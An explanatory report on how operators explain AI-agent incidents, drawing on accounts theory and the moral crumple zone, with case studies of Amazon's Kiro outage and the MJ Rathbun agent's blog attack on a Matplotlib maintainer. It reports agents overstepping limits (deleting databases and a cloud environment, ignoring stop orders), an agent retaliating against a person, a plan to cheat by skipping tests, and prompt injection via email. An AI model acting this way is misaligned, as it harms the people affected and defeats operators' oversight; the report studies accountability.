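# How operators explain and disown what their AI agents did after an incident

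## What operators say after an agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as email, code repositories or cloud services. For example, an agent asked about a crowded inbox opens the mailbox and starts archiving, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. Most current agents run on a language model, which repeatedly chooses the next action based on its instructions and what the tools have returned. Usually nobody approves every step, which saves the user time but also means that harm can occur before anyone notices.

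*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes three cases in which an agent caused harm: a Replit coding agent deleted 1,206 executive records from a customer's database, an Amazon coding tool deleted and rebuilt a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage, and an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a researcher's email while she told it to stop. An account is what the person or company running the agent says publicly after such an incident about what happened and who should answer for it.

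### The parties and the set-up

Several parties contribute to what an agent does, and an account can shift blame towards any of them. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent up, gives it access and instructions, and can shut it down. The developer is the company that trained the agent's underlying model. A laboratory testing its own model is both developer and operator. Incident databases and the EU's AI Act use the similar term "deployer". Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that the Act's definition excludes people who use an AI system privately. Such users, including hobbyists, are still operators in this report.

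An operator may fault tool and cloud providers, which run the services the agent acts on, for offering no confirmation step or no backup. The person harmed may be a stranger, a customer or the operator, and operators sometimes claim that this person brought the trouble on themselves. Blame placed on the agent tends to have no consequences, because the agent cannot pay compensation or lose a job.

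When a customer writes an agent's instructions and a company hosts the agent, they share the operator's role, and each can say that the other was in charge.

How much an operator contributed to the harm depends largely on four parts of the set-up. One is the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request every time it is used. Developers write one for their own products, and a business that builds on someone else's model usually writes another. Small edits to a system prompt can have large effects. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, after which Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

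A persona file is a text file that sets out the personality and principles an agent should act on. OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent, uses one named SOUL.md. An operator can write the file, keep a default or let the agent edit it. Someone who tells an agent to be combative has contributed to a combative message it sends, even if they didn't order that message.

Tool access determines what the agent can reach, such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access among the causes of incidents, and mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer stopped working. Permission is hard to reason about afterwards because, as Huang argues, people authorise a task in ordinary language, the software checks permission for single operations, and the harm is an outcome. A user might approve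 dozens of operations in a row without seeing what they will lead to.

A log is a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, actions and approvals. A fuller record may include the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's notes showed a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests. Public incident databases usually lack such material because reporting is voluntary and logs can contain private data. Outsiders therefore tend to have very little to check the operator's account against.

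### Excuses and justifications

Operators' accounts can be sorted into justifications and excuses, a distinction J. L. Austin drew in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone accused of doing something bad offers a justification when they admit the act but argue that it was good, sensible or permissible. They offer an excuse when they admit that the act was bad but argue that it isn't fair to say, without further explanation, that they did it. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, presumably because the crash headed off something worse, while "There was a wasp" is an excuse.

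In *Accounts* (1968), the sociologists Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman gave Austin's distinction the form that later writers use. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. A soldier who has killed can justify it by saying that the dead were enemies who deserved it, or excuse it by saying that he was under orders. Their definition of an account also covers statements about somebody else's behaviour, so it applies to operators, who are usually explaining something that the agent did.

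Austin remarked that "few excuses get us out of it completely", and that the best defence for breaking a dish may be clumsiness, which is itself a fault. Similarly, an operator who says that the agent would not stop also admits to running an agent that they could not stop.

An audience may accept an account in one case and reject the same kind of account in another. Scott and Lyman observed that a plea of accident works because accidents are rare for any one person, and someone who keeps having the same accident gets a reputation instead of sympathy. Acceptance also depends on how serious the harm is. People may forgive an owner who carelessly let a pet turtle drown, but they will not forgive the same carelessness with a baby. So an explanation that satisfies readers when an agent loses a draft may fail when it deletes a company's records.

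An excuse can also come from someone other than the accused. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes a game warden who finds a hunter with an untagged deer and tells him that he has to "remember" to tag it first thing. The hunter, who had not yet offered an excuse, then says he forgot. A reporter who asks an operator why the agent "went rogue" may be suggesting an excuse in the same way.

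Excuses and justifications are not always easy to tell apart. Austin's example is provocation. A man who says he was provoked may mean that he was not fully in control of himself, which is an excuse, or that he was entitled to hit back, which is a justification. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that it has proved difficult to agree on what the difference is. A rough distinction is enough for sorting operators' statements, as long as one remembers that a single statement can contain both.

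### The responsibility gap

A philosophical argument underlies these excuses, though few operators would think to cite it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the usual rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the consequences while it works as specified, and its manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This rule assumes they have control over the machine, but they have less control when it learns in use, because it changes the rules by which it acts. Suppose a self-adjusting elevator strands an executive for half an hour and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the elevator had altered its own settings in response to traffic in the building. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to justly take responsibility, and called this the responsibility gap.

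One reply is that people become responsible when they give an agent the freedom to act, so there is no gap in responsibility later. Even if operators cannot predict what an agent will do, they know that they cannot, and they still choose whether to start it, what it can access and who will watch it. Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators with unpredictable behaviour without a proper warning, but he treated this as a different point, partly because a safer system might not be available. The lack of a safer alternative is some defence for another of his examples, a cancer-detecting machine meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. It is a much weaker defence for a hobbyist's agent, which nobody needed to run. The reply does not justify blaming whichever human was closest, a mistake that Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple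 zone" describes.

### Three recurring moves

Three accounts come up repeatedly in the public incidents of 2025 and 2026. The phrases in the left-hand column are labels, not quotations, and operators may use quite different words.

| Move | Factual claim | Claim about blame | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent decided" | The agent chose the act, and nobody instructed it to | Denies authorship: the act was the agent's, not the operator's | Excuse |
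| "I told it to stop" | The operator gave an order or set a limit, and the agent did not comply | Denies control: the operator tried to prevent the harm and could not | Excuse |
| "It was right on the merits" | The agent's work or argument was sound | Denies wrongness: the act was acceptable, or the complaint is misplaced | Justification |

Denying authorship is close to what Scott and Lyman called scapegoating, in which a person shifts responsibility onto someone else. An operator who says "the agent decided" may be telling the truth but explaining little. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, system prompts, the surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and errors in the agent's own processing. The processing errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from the other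 factors, several of which people chose. If an agent leaks private data because it followed instructions hidden in an email, the agent did send the data, but somebody connected it to the mailbox and left incoming text unfiltered.

An operator who says "I told it to stop" is making an excuse similar to what Scott and Lyman called defeasibility, in which the speaker pleads a lack of knowledge or free will. The operator is claiming that the outcome went against their will. Whether the excuse holds depends on details that only a log can show, such as when the operator sent the order and whether it was still in the agent's context window when the harm occurred.

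An operator who makes the merits defence doesn't need to disown anything. The defence often comes with what Scott and Lyman call condemnation of the condemners, the claim that the critics have done as bad or worse and nobody minded. In principle, it is awkward to combine the merits defence with either excuse, because an operator who makes an excuse concedes that the act was bad, while one who offers a justification denies it. An operator can avoid the contradiction by defending one part of the act and disowning another, for instance by defending the code an agent wrote but disowning how it behaved towards the person who rejected it.

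### Who speaks, and who stays silent

As of December 2026, there appears to be no systematic study of what operators say after agent incidents. The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the whole field of AI incident analysis as "nascent". The three moves therefore come from reading individual cases, and nobody yet knows how common each one is.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting operators' responses in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They used a language model to extract the reported responses from one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three public repositories of AI incidents, and to sort them into 32 types. Of the 6,893 classifiable entries, between 3.3% and 4.4%, depending on the repository, contained "denial and defensive-based actions". They think denial is probably undercounted, because a company that stays silent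 or stalls rarely generates an article. The breadth of the category is a bigger problem for this report. It covers all kinds of AI systems and combines organisations that reject responsibility with those that deny any harm occurred, so the figures can't be used to separate excuses from justifications.

Operators seem to stay silent far more often than they make any of the moves. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. Only 48 included a report that editors had tagged as a public response. Among incidents added since tagging began in 2023, the share was 5.8%. Both figures are probably too low, because a company's comment in an ordinary news story may go untagged. Even so, having a known company to ask did not seem to help. Many incidents drew few or no formal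 responses, although a large technology firm had both built and deployed the system. The study also found tentative signs that harmed organisations get fuller answers than individual users do.

Legal duties to disclose change this less than one might expect. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, and Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. This low rate is not evidence of law-breaking, because a risk is material only if a reasonable investor would care about it, and one incident at a very large firm may not qualify. But a company can discuss a danger in its filings without describing any incident. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of disclosed risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Hobbyists and private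 companies don't make these filings, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in the wider collection involved no company registered with the US securities regulator.

An account is available for study only if the harm became visible, a journalist or the victim publicised it, and the operator chose to speak. Scott and Lyman noted that people have strategies for avoiding accounts, and for an operator whom nobody has identified, the easiest is to say nothing. The direction of the resulting bias is partly a guess. An operator with an embarrassing log has more reason to keep quiet than one with a good story, which would make the published accounts look better than the typical case. But the press favours dramatic failures at large English-speaking companies, where an operator may have to say something however bad the log looks.

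## When the nearest human takes the blame: the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who work with automated systems, except that here the human protects the machine. When such a system fails, a person who had little control over it can take the blame, while the technology keeps its good reputation. Elish calls these people operators, but they are pilots, control-room staff and test drivers, who did not set up the systems they work with.

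The pattern starts when a machine controls most of a task but a person remains formally responsible for it. American aviation rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the software handles. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

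Sooner or later a situation arises that the machine's designers did not plan for, and someone who has mostly been watching has to act at once. People do this badly, because their skills fade and their attention drops while the automation is working. Afterwards, journalists and official investigators concentrate on what that person did in the last few minutes. Elish argues that this differs from ordinary scapegoating because the blame can fall on that person by accident, as a result of how the system divides control and responsibility.

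### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control-room staff thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

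The staff knew the plant was malfunctioning, but they had poor information about how. No instrument showed them the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Nothing in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed. Elish also points to managers outside the control room, who had chosen to keep the reactor running even though the clogged pipe that the maintenance workers were trying to fix had caused trouble for weeks.

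Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated the accident described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode in which it no longer prevented a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

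A stall warning sounded early, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the design of the plane made recovery harder. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point the two were pushing in opposite directions. The two junior pilots had mostly flown highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice at flying by hand.

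French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American news outlets put the pilots in the headlines. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors. Airbus had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

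Elish opened her paper with a case that was still unresolved when she wrote. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel.

The US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to step in. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber did this to reduce the risk of the car behaving erratically. The driver, Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the crash.

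The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of safety drivers and its lack of measures against their complacency. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

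Within days of the crash, before any of these findings, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so Polk, a county attorney from outside the area, reviewed the case. She found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and her one-page letter gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also warned that the crash video probably did not show events accurately and recommended that an expert analyze what the driver could have seen.

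Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, her lawyer said at the hearing that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and the prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Authorities said that she was watching a television show, while her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on one phone while the show played on another.

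The case fits Elish's pattern only in part. Investigators examined Uber's conduct and published their findings, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme. But only Vasquez received a criminal sentence, although Uber's decisions had left one distracted person as the last safeguard.

### Blaming the human or blaming the agent

Pilots and safety drivers are there to watch the machine. An AI agent often has nobody watching it, and the nearest human may be whoever typed the request, granted the access or clicked "approve". Elish describes an early version of that approval, Tesla's 2015 proposal to let its cars change lanes by themselves once the driver had signed off by using the turn signal.

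Medsker and Virmani argue in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that companies often use approval steps for agents as legal cover. If the agent does damage, the person who should have refused is held responsible. They argue that approval counts as real oversight only if that person knows why the agent proposes an action and whether anyone can undo it, has enough time to judge, and has the power to refuse, enforced by the software.

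The human who takes the blame may not work for the company. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving test cars and attributed nearly all the accidents, many of them rear-end collisions, to human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways the people behind them did not expect. If so, the cars shared control of the situation, but the other drivers took the blame.

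The crumple zone can also work in reverse, with the agent taking the blame and protecting the person who set it up. As early as 1996, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology whom Elish cites, listed "blaming the computer" among the barriers to accountability. Blaming an agent is more convincing than blaming a jammed valve, because an agent makes plans and can state reasons for them, so it can seem to have decided something. Medsker and Virmani call "autonomous behavior" a terminal explanation, because it appears to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible. The next section examines an account of this kind from an operator whose agent attacked a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib in a blog post.

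Three circumstances seem to affect who or what gets blamed, based on a handful of cases. Experiments on how people assign blame come later.

Early statements matter because reporters have little else to use. At Three Mile Island they relied on press releases from plant managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, and the early coverage blamed the staff. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but those accidents came to light slowly. By the time the press reported them, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software, and the *New York Times* ran a headline blaming a "Computer Mistake". A hobbyist whose agent causes harm is in an unusual position. They are the nearest human, but they may also be the first person to explain what happened, which would let them blame the agent before anyone blames them.

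Whoever holds the records can decide which mistakes other people see. In Tempe, television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down, but no camera had recorded Uber's decision to remove the second safety driver. The operator of an AI agent usually holds its log. A company can describe an engineer's mistake and keep the agent's actions private. A hobbyist can publish the agent's strangest messages and leave out the instructions that led to them.

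The third circumstance is whether the speaker sells the agent. A company that does may lose customers if people think the agent is unreliable, so it has a reason to blame the user. An operator who uses another company's agent has much less to lose by blaming the agent.

### Amazon, the *Financial Times* and Kiro

In its dispute with the *Financial Times* over Kiro, the coding agent it sells, Amazon blamed the user, who was one of its own engineers. In February 2026 the newspaper reported on an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four unnamed people told it that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours.

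Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee described this outage and another involving an AI tool as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were "user error, not AI error". It then published a rebuttal on 20 February that blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

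Amazon's explanation combines several claims, and it published very little to support them.

| Amazon's claim | Published support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" | Amazon's word | Who set the permissions, and whether it was the engineer who used Kiro |
| Any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem | None | Whether a person would have chosen to delete the environment |
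| Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, by default | Amazon's description of the product | Whether that setting was on, and whether anyone approved the deletion |
| The event was "extremely limited" | Amazon's statements that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers inquired about it | How long it lasted, since Amazon called it brief and did not address the figure of 13 hours |
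| Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools | None | How Amazon counts mistakes, and whether it includes those that engineers catch in time |

The two sides disagree mostly about which cause deserves the blame, and less about the facts than the word "rebuttal" suggests. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved, though it called this a "coincidence", and its statement did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Gizmodo answered the claim about other tools by noting that a person could have made the same error but didn't.

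"User error" is also an odd way to describe misconfigured access controls. If somebody else at Amazon assigned the role, the engineer who used Kiro did not make the configuration mistake. Amazon's remedy was to change its process by requiring peer review for access to live systems, although The Stack noted that it was unclear whether this included access for an agent.

Outsiders cannot settle any of this. Amazon never publicly shared its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The newspaper's version relies on anonymous employees, who may have had their own complaints about Amazon's push to adopt AI. The company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

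Medsker and Virmani treat the case as a textbook moral crumple zone, in which the engineer took the blame for something no human could have prevented, but the published evidence does not support so strong a claim. The senior employee who called the outages foreseeable evidently thought someone could have prevented them, and it isn't known whether the engineer could have stopped Kiro. Amazon's statement also did not name the engineer, who therefore probably suffered much less personally than Vasquez did.

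A weaker version of the claim does seem right. Amazon both operated the agent and sold it. By blaming a user instead of saying "the agent decided", it cleared the product but accepted some fault as the operator, since the engineer and the access controls were its own.

Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that the cause was "unrelated to AI". But according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, among the contributing factors. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a CNBC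 report that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The reported removal is a good reason to want the records as well as Amazon's summary, though it doesn't prove that Amazon was hiding anything, since a draft can be wrong.

Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon defended the reputation of its AI at the expense of its engineers. Quinn observes that Amazon normally responds to an outage with a short status notice and sometimes a technical summary. This time it published two rebuttals of the Financial Times in three weeks. The difference gives some support to Quinn's argument, though Amazon may simply have believed that the articles were wrong.

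### Criticisms of the concept

The idea of a moral crumple zone can be used to excuse people who did have control. Nolan describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Claude Code can be set to ask for permission, and Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He was the nearest human, but he had also decided how much freedom to give the agent, so it was reasonable for him to take the blame.

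Elish's definition excludes someone like Grigorev because it covers only people with limited control. She accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But she does not say how limited a person's control has to be.

Vasquez is a hard case because she and Uber were both at fault, and neither's fault cancels the other's. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, attributes her distraction to vigilance decrement, the loss of attention that sets in when people passively monitor a system that mostly works. That may be part of the explanation, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, which is different from slowly losing concentration. She could have put the phone away, and Uber could have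 kept a second person in the car.

A reasonable test for blaming someone is whether they had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. Grigorev had all three, at least until he handed the work over. The staff at Three Mile Island lacked the information. Nobody outside Amazon can say which of these the engineer who used Kiro had.

Researchers in systems safety object to looking for a single culprit. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that accidents have several contributing causes, so there may be no single root cause such as operator error. They also warn that common approaches to AI safety shift responsibility onto front-line developers and end users. Spreading blame so widely risks leaving nobody answerable, which is partly why they want organisations to keep responsibilities traceable.

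Another criticism is that Elish looks only at what happens after a failure. Medsker and Virmani point out that people also prevent many failures by correcting automated systems, which then get the credit for being reliable. Some of this work is poorly paid, such as labelling data, but well-paid engineers also lose time to it and get little credit. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers.

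Elish set out to explain how people assign blame after accidents, so her theory doesn't need to cover every contribution that workers make. But the work of correcting AI errors does affect who seems to be at fault. An executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but would have crashed the company's database if they had released it. They didn't, so there was no outage. If a company counts only outages, its AI tools will look more reliable than they are, and the next failure will look more like the fault of whoever missed it. Amazon's peer-review requirement may well prevent some failures, but it also adds a reviewer who can be blamed for approving the change.

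## "The agent decided": the Matplotlib blog post

An agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer. In February 2026, its anonymous operator wrote that they did not know why it had "decided" to do so. The operator attributed the decision to the agent, whereas Amazon blamed one of its engineers and cleared its agent that same month.

### A rejected pull request

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib as a volunteer. It is a free Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent with its own account on GitHub, the site where the volunteers manage Matplotlib's code, submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Shambaugh closed it because the project requires a human who understands each change and because he had set this task aside for beginners. He wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit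 Piece on Me* that closing it was routine.

The agent searched Scott Shambaugh's past contributions and on 11 February published an essay of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear that AI would replace him. The essay included some invented details. The agent then posted a link to it under the closed pull request.

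A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), reads like a report on a finished job. The agent lists what it did under the heading "Counterattack" and gives the commands it used to look up "the target". The post's lessons include "Research is weaponizable", and its next steps include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down". The post doesn't mention any instruction from a human, though the agent could have left one out.

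Within three days the agent also posted an apology, quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, in which it promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". But it kept submitting code to other projects, and on 15 February it was still writing, in *The Complexity of Community* (Rathbun, 2026), about how to keep its pull requests moving. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had claimed ownership of the agent.

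Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. A notice attributed to the operator then said that the agent would stop on 17 February and that its virtual machine, the isolated computer environment it ran in, would be permanently deleted, leaving its internals "unrecoverable". The messages between operator and agent would settle most of the questions that follow, but they are probably gone if the operator did delete the machine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists two deployers, one unknown and the other MJ Rathbun itself.

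### What the operator denied and admitted

In the extract that bb88 posted as *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, the statement opens with "I'm not going to tell you who I am." The rest of the statement is the word of someone whose reputation won't suffer if it is false.

In the passages that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator says they told MJ Rathbun to be "an autonomous scientific coder" that would find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. By using the word "autonomous", the operator admits that the agent's independence was part of the assignment. The operator also sent the agent to deal with strangers, none of whom had agreed to take part in what the operator calls "a kind of social experiment".

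The operator then seems to deny involvement, writing that "I do very little guidance" from day to day, but the next few sentences describe quite a lot of it. The operator told the agent to create and manage its own cron reminders, which are tasks that a computer starts on a schedule, for checking for mentions, finding projects, submitting code and responding to issues. The operator also told it to set up a website, "blog frequently" and "document engagement on GitHub", so that the operator "could just read what it was doing" instead of getting messages.

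This instruction to blog is probably the most damaging admission in the statement. The attack on Shambaugh was a blog post about the agent's dealings with someone on GitHub, and the operator had told the agent to write about such dealings, though they may not have ordered that particular post. Because they monitored the agent through the blog, they would normally learn what it had written only once it was public.

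The operator then quotes their own messages, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment on a pull request, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent had been bringing these comments to a human, who told it not to. It is unclear whether the agent told the operator about Shambaugh's rejection before it retaliated.

Only then does the excuse arrive. "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to post a takedown, the operator writes, and three denials follow:

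- They did not instruct the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile. This denies an order, and says nothing about the standing instructions.
- They did not tell it what to say or how to respond. (The published sentence actually reads "I did tell it what to say", but it stands between two denials and has evidently lost a "not".) This fits awkwardly with "respond how you want", which did tell the agent how to respond, namely however it liked.
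- They did not review the post before it went up. This is as much a confession as a denial, since nobody else was in a position to review it.

The agent later reported that people were reacting badly to its post. The operator writes that their only reply was "you should act more professional". They therefore knew there was a problem while the agent was still running, and by their own account they did not tell it to take the post down. The agent gave a different version in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, writing that its operator had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". It also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself this guidance, so its account is weak evidence. In both versions, the guidance came after the attack.

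The operator adds, "I'm sure the mob expects more", a small example of what sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called condemnation of the condemners. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." An excuse normally admits that harm was done, but the "if" leaves that open.

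The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to shut it down.

### The persona file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It begins "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Later lines instruct the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The instruction under "Don't stand down" is to push back and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" reads "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

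Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets round its safety training, and this file doesn't contain one. He quotes another writer, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". But he doesn't find the result mysterious. He said in an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the agent had not gone far "outside the rails". The file describes a type of person who is common on the internet, and such people do lash out when someone turns them down.

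No outsider knows whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default file includes text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. But the use of "Your" for "You're" in "Your a scientific programming God" looks like a human mistake. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others.

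The operator bears some blame whether or not they wrote the lines. They either chose the words themselves or let an agent rewrite its own character and talk to strangers without checking what it had turned into.

### Why hands-off operation makes denial easy

If MJ Rathbun had insulted a different maintainer or published someone's password, the operator could have truthfully issued the same three denials. Anyone who gives an agent a broad job, puts it on a schedule, discourages its questions and reads the results afterwards can truthfully say "I did not instruct it" about almost anything it does. The denial is true because of how they set the agent up, so it isn't evidence that they set it up carefully.

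Other choices made the denial hard to check. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent used its own accounts on an isolated machine, which protected the operator's personal data and made the operator harder to identify.

This creates a bad incentive for operators not to read their agents' drafts. An operator who read every draft would probably have stopped this post, but if a nasty one had slipped past, they would have had a much worse excuse than somebody who read nothing. Jonas, another blogger, argues that the hands-off approach works as "a shield against responsibility", because the operator treats the software as an independent subordinate instead of a tool.

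Nothing suggests that this operator planned it that way. Shambaugh points out that a large part of OpenClaw's appeal is that its agents need no attention. Most users presumably never think about what they would say after an incident.

### Three explanations and their odds

All of this assumes the operator is telling the truth, and not everyone does. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* also found some of the reaction too credulous.

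Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave each of them odds, which are personal estimates and not the result of a calculation.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted the attack, and nobody instructed, reviewed or approved it | 75% | It worked around the clock for 59 hours and produced long posts faster than a person could. It apologised and attacked nobody else. The post stayed up after the apology, as if no operator was there. |
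| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology. They could message the agent at any time, and may have made up the persona file. The hype around OpenClaw gave them a reason to pretend. |
| A human wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent had done this before. An early study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. |

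The figure of 59 hours comes from the agent's public activity on GitHub, which Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed Shambaugh how to extract. The agent was active regularly, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, so this is good evidence against a human posing as an agent, but much weaker evidence against an operator who sent one message at the right moment. Shambaugh accepted this when he told Weiss that somebody could have steered the agent for part of the time, though clearly not for all of it.

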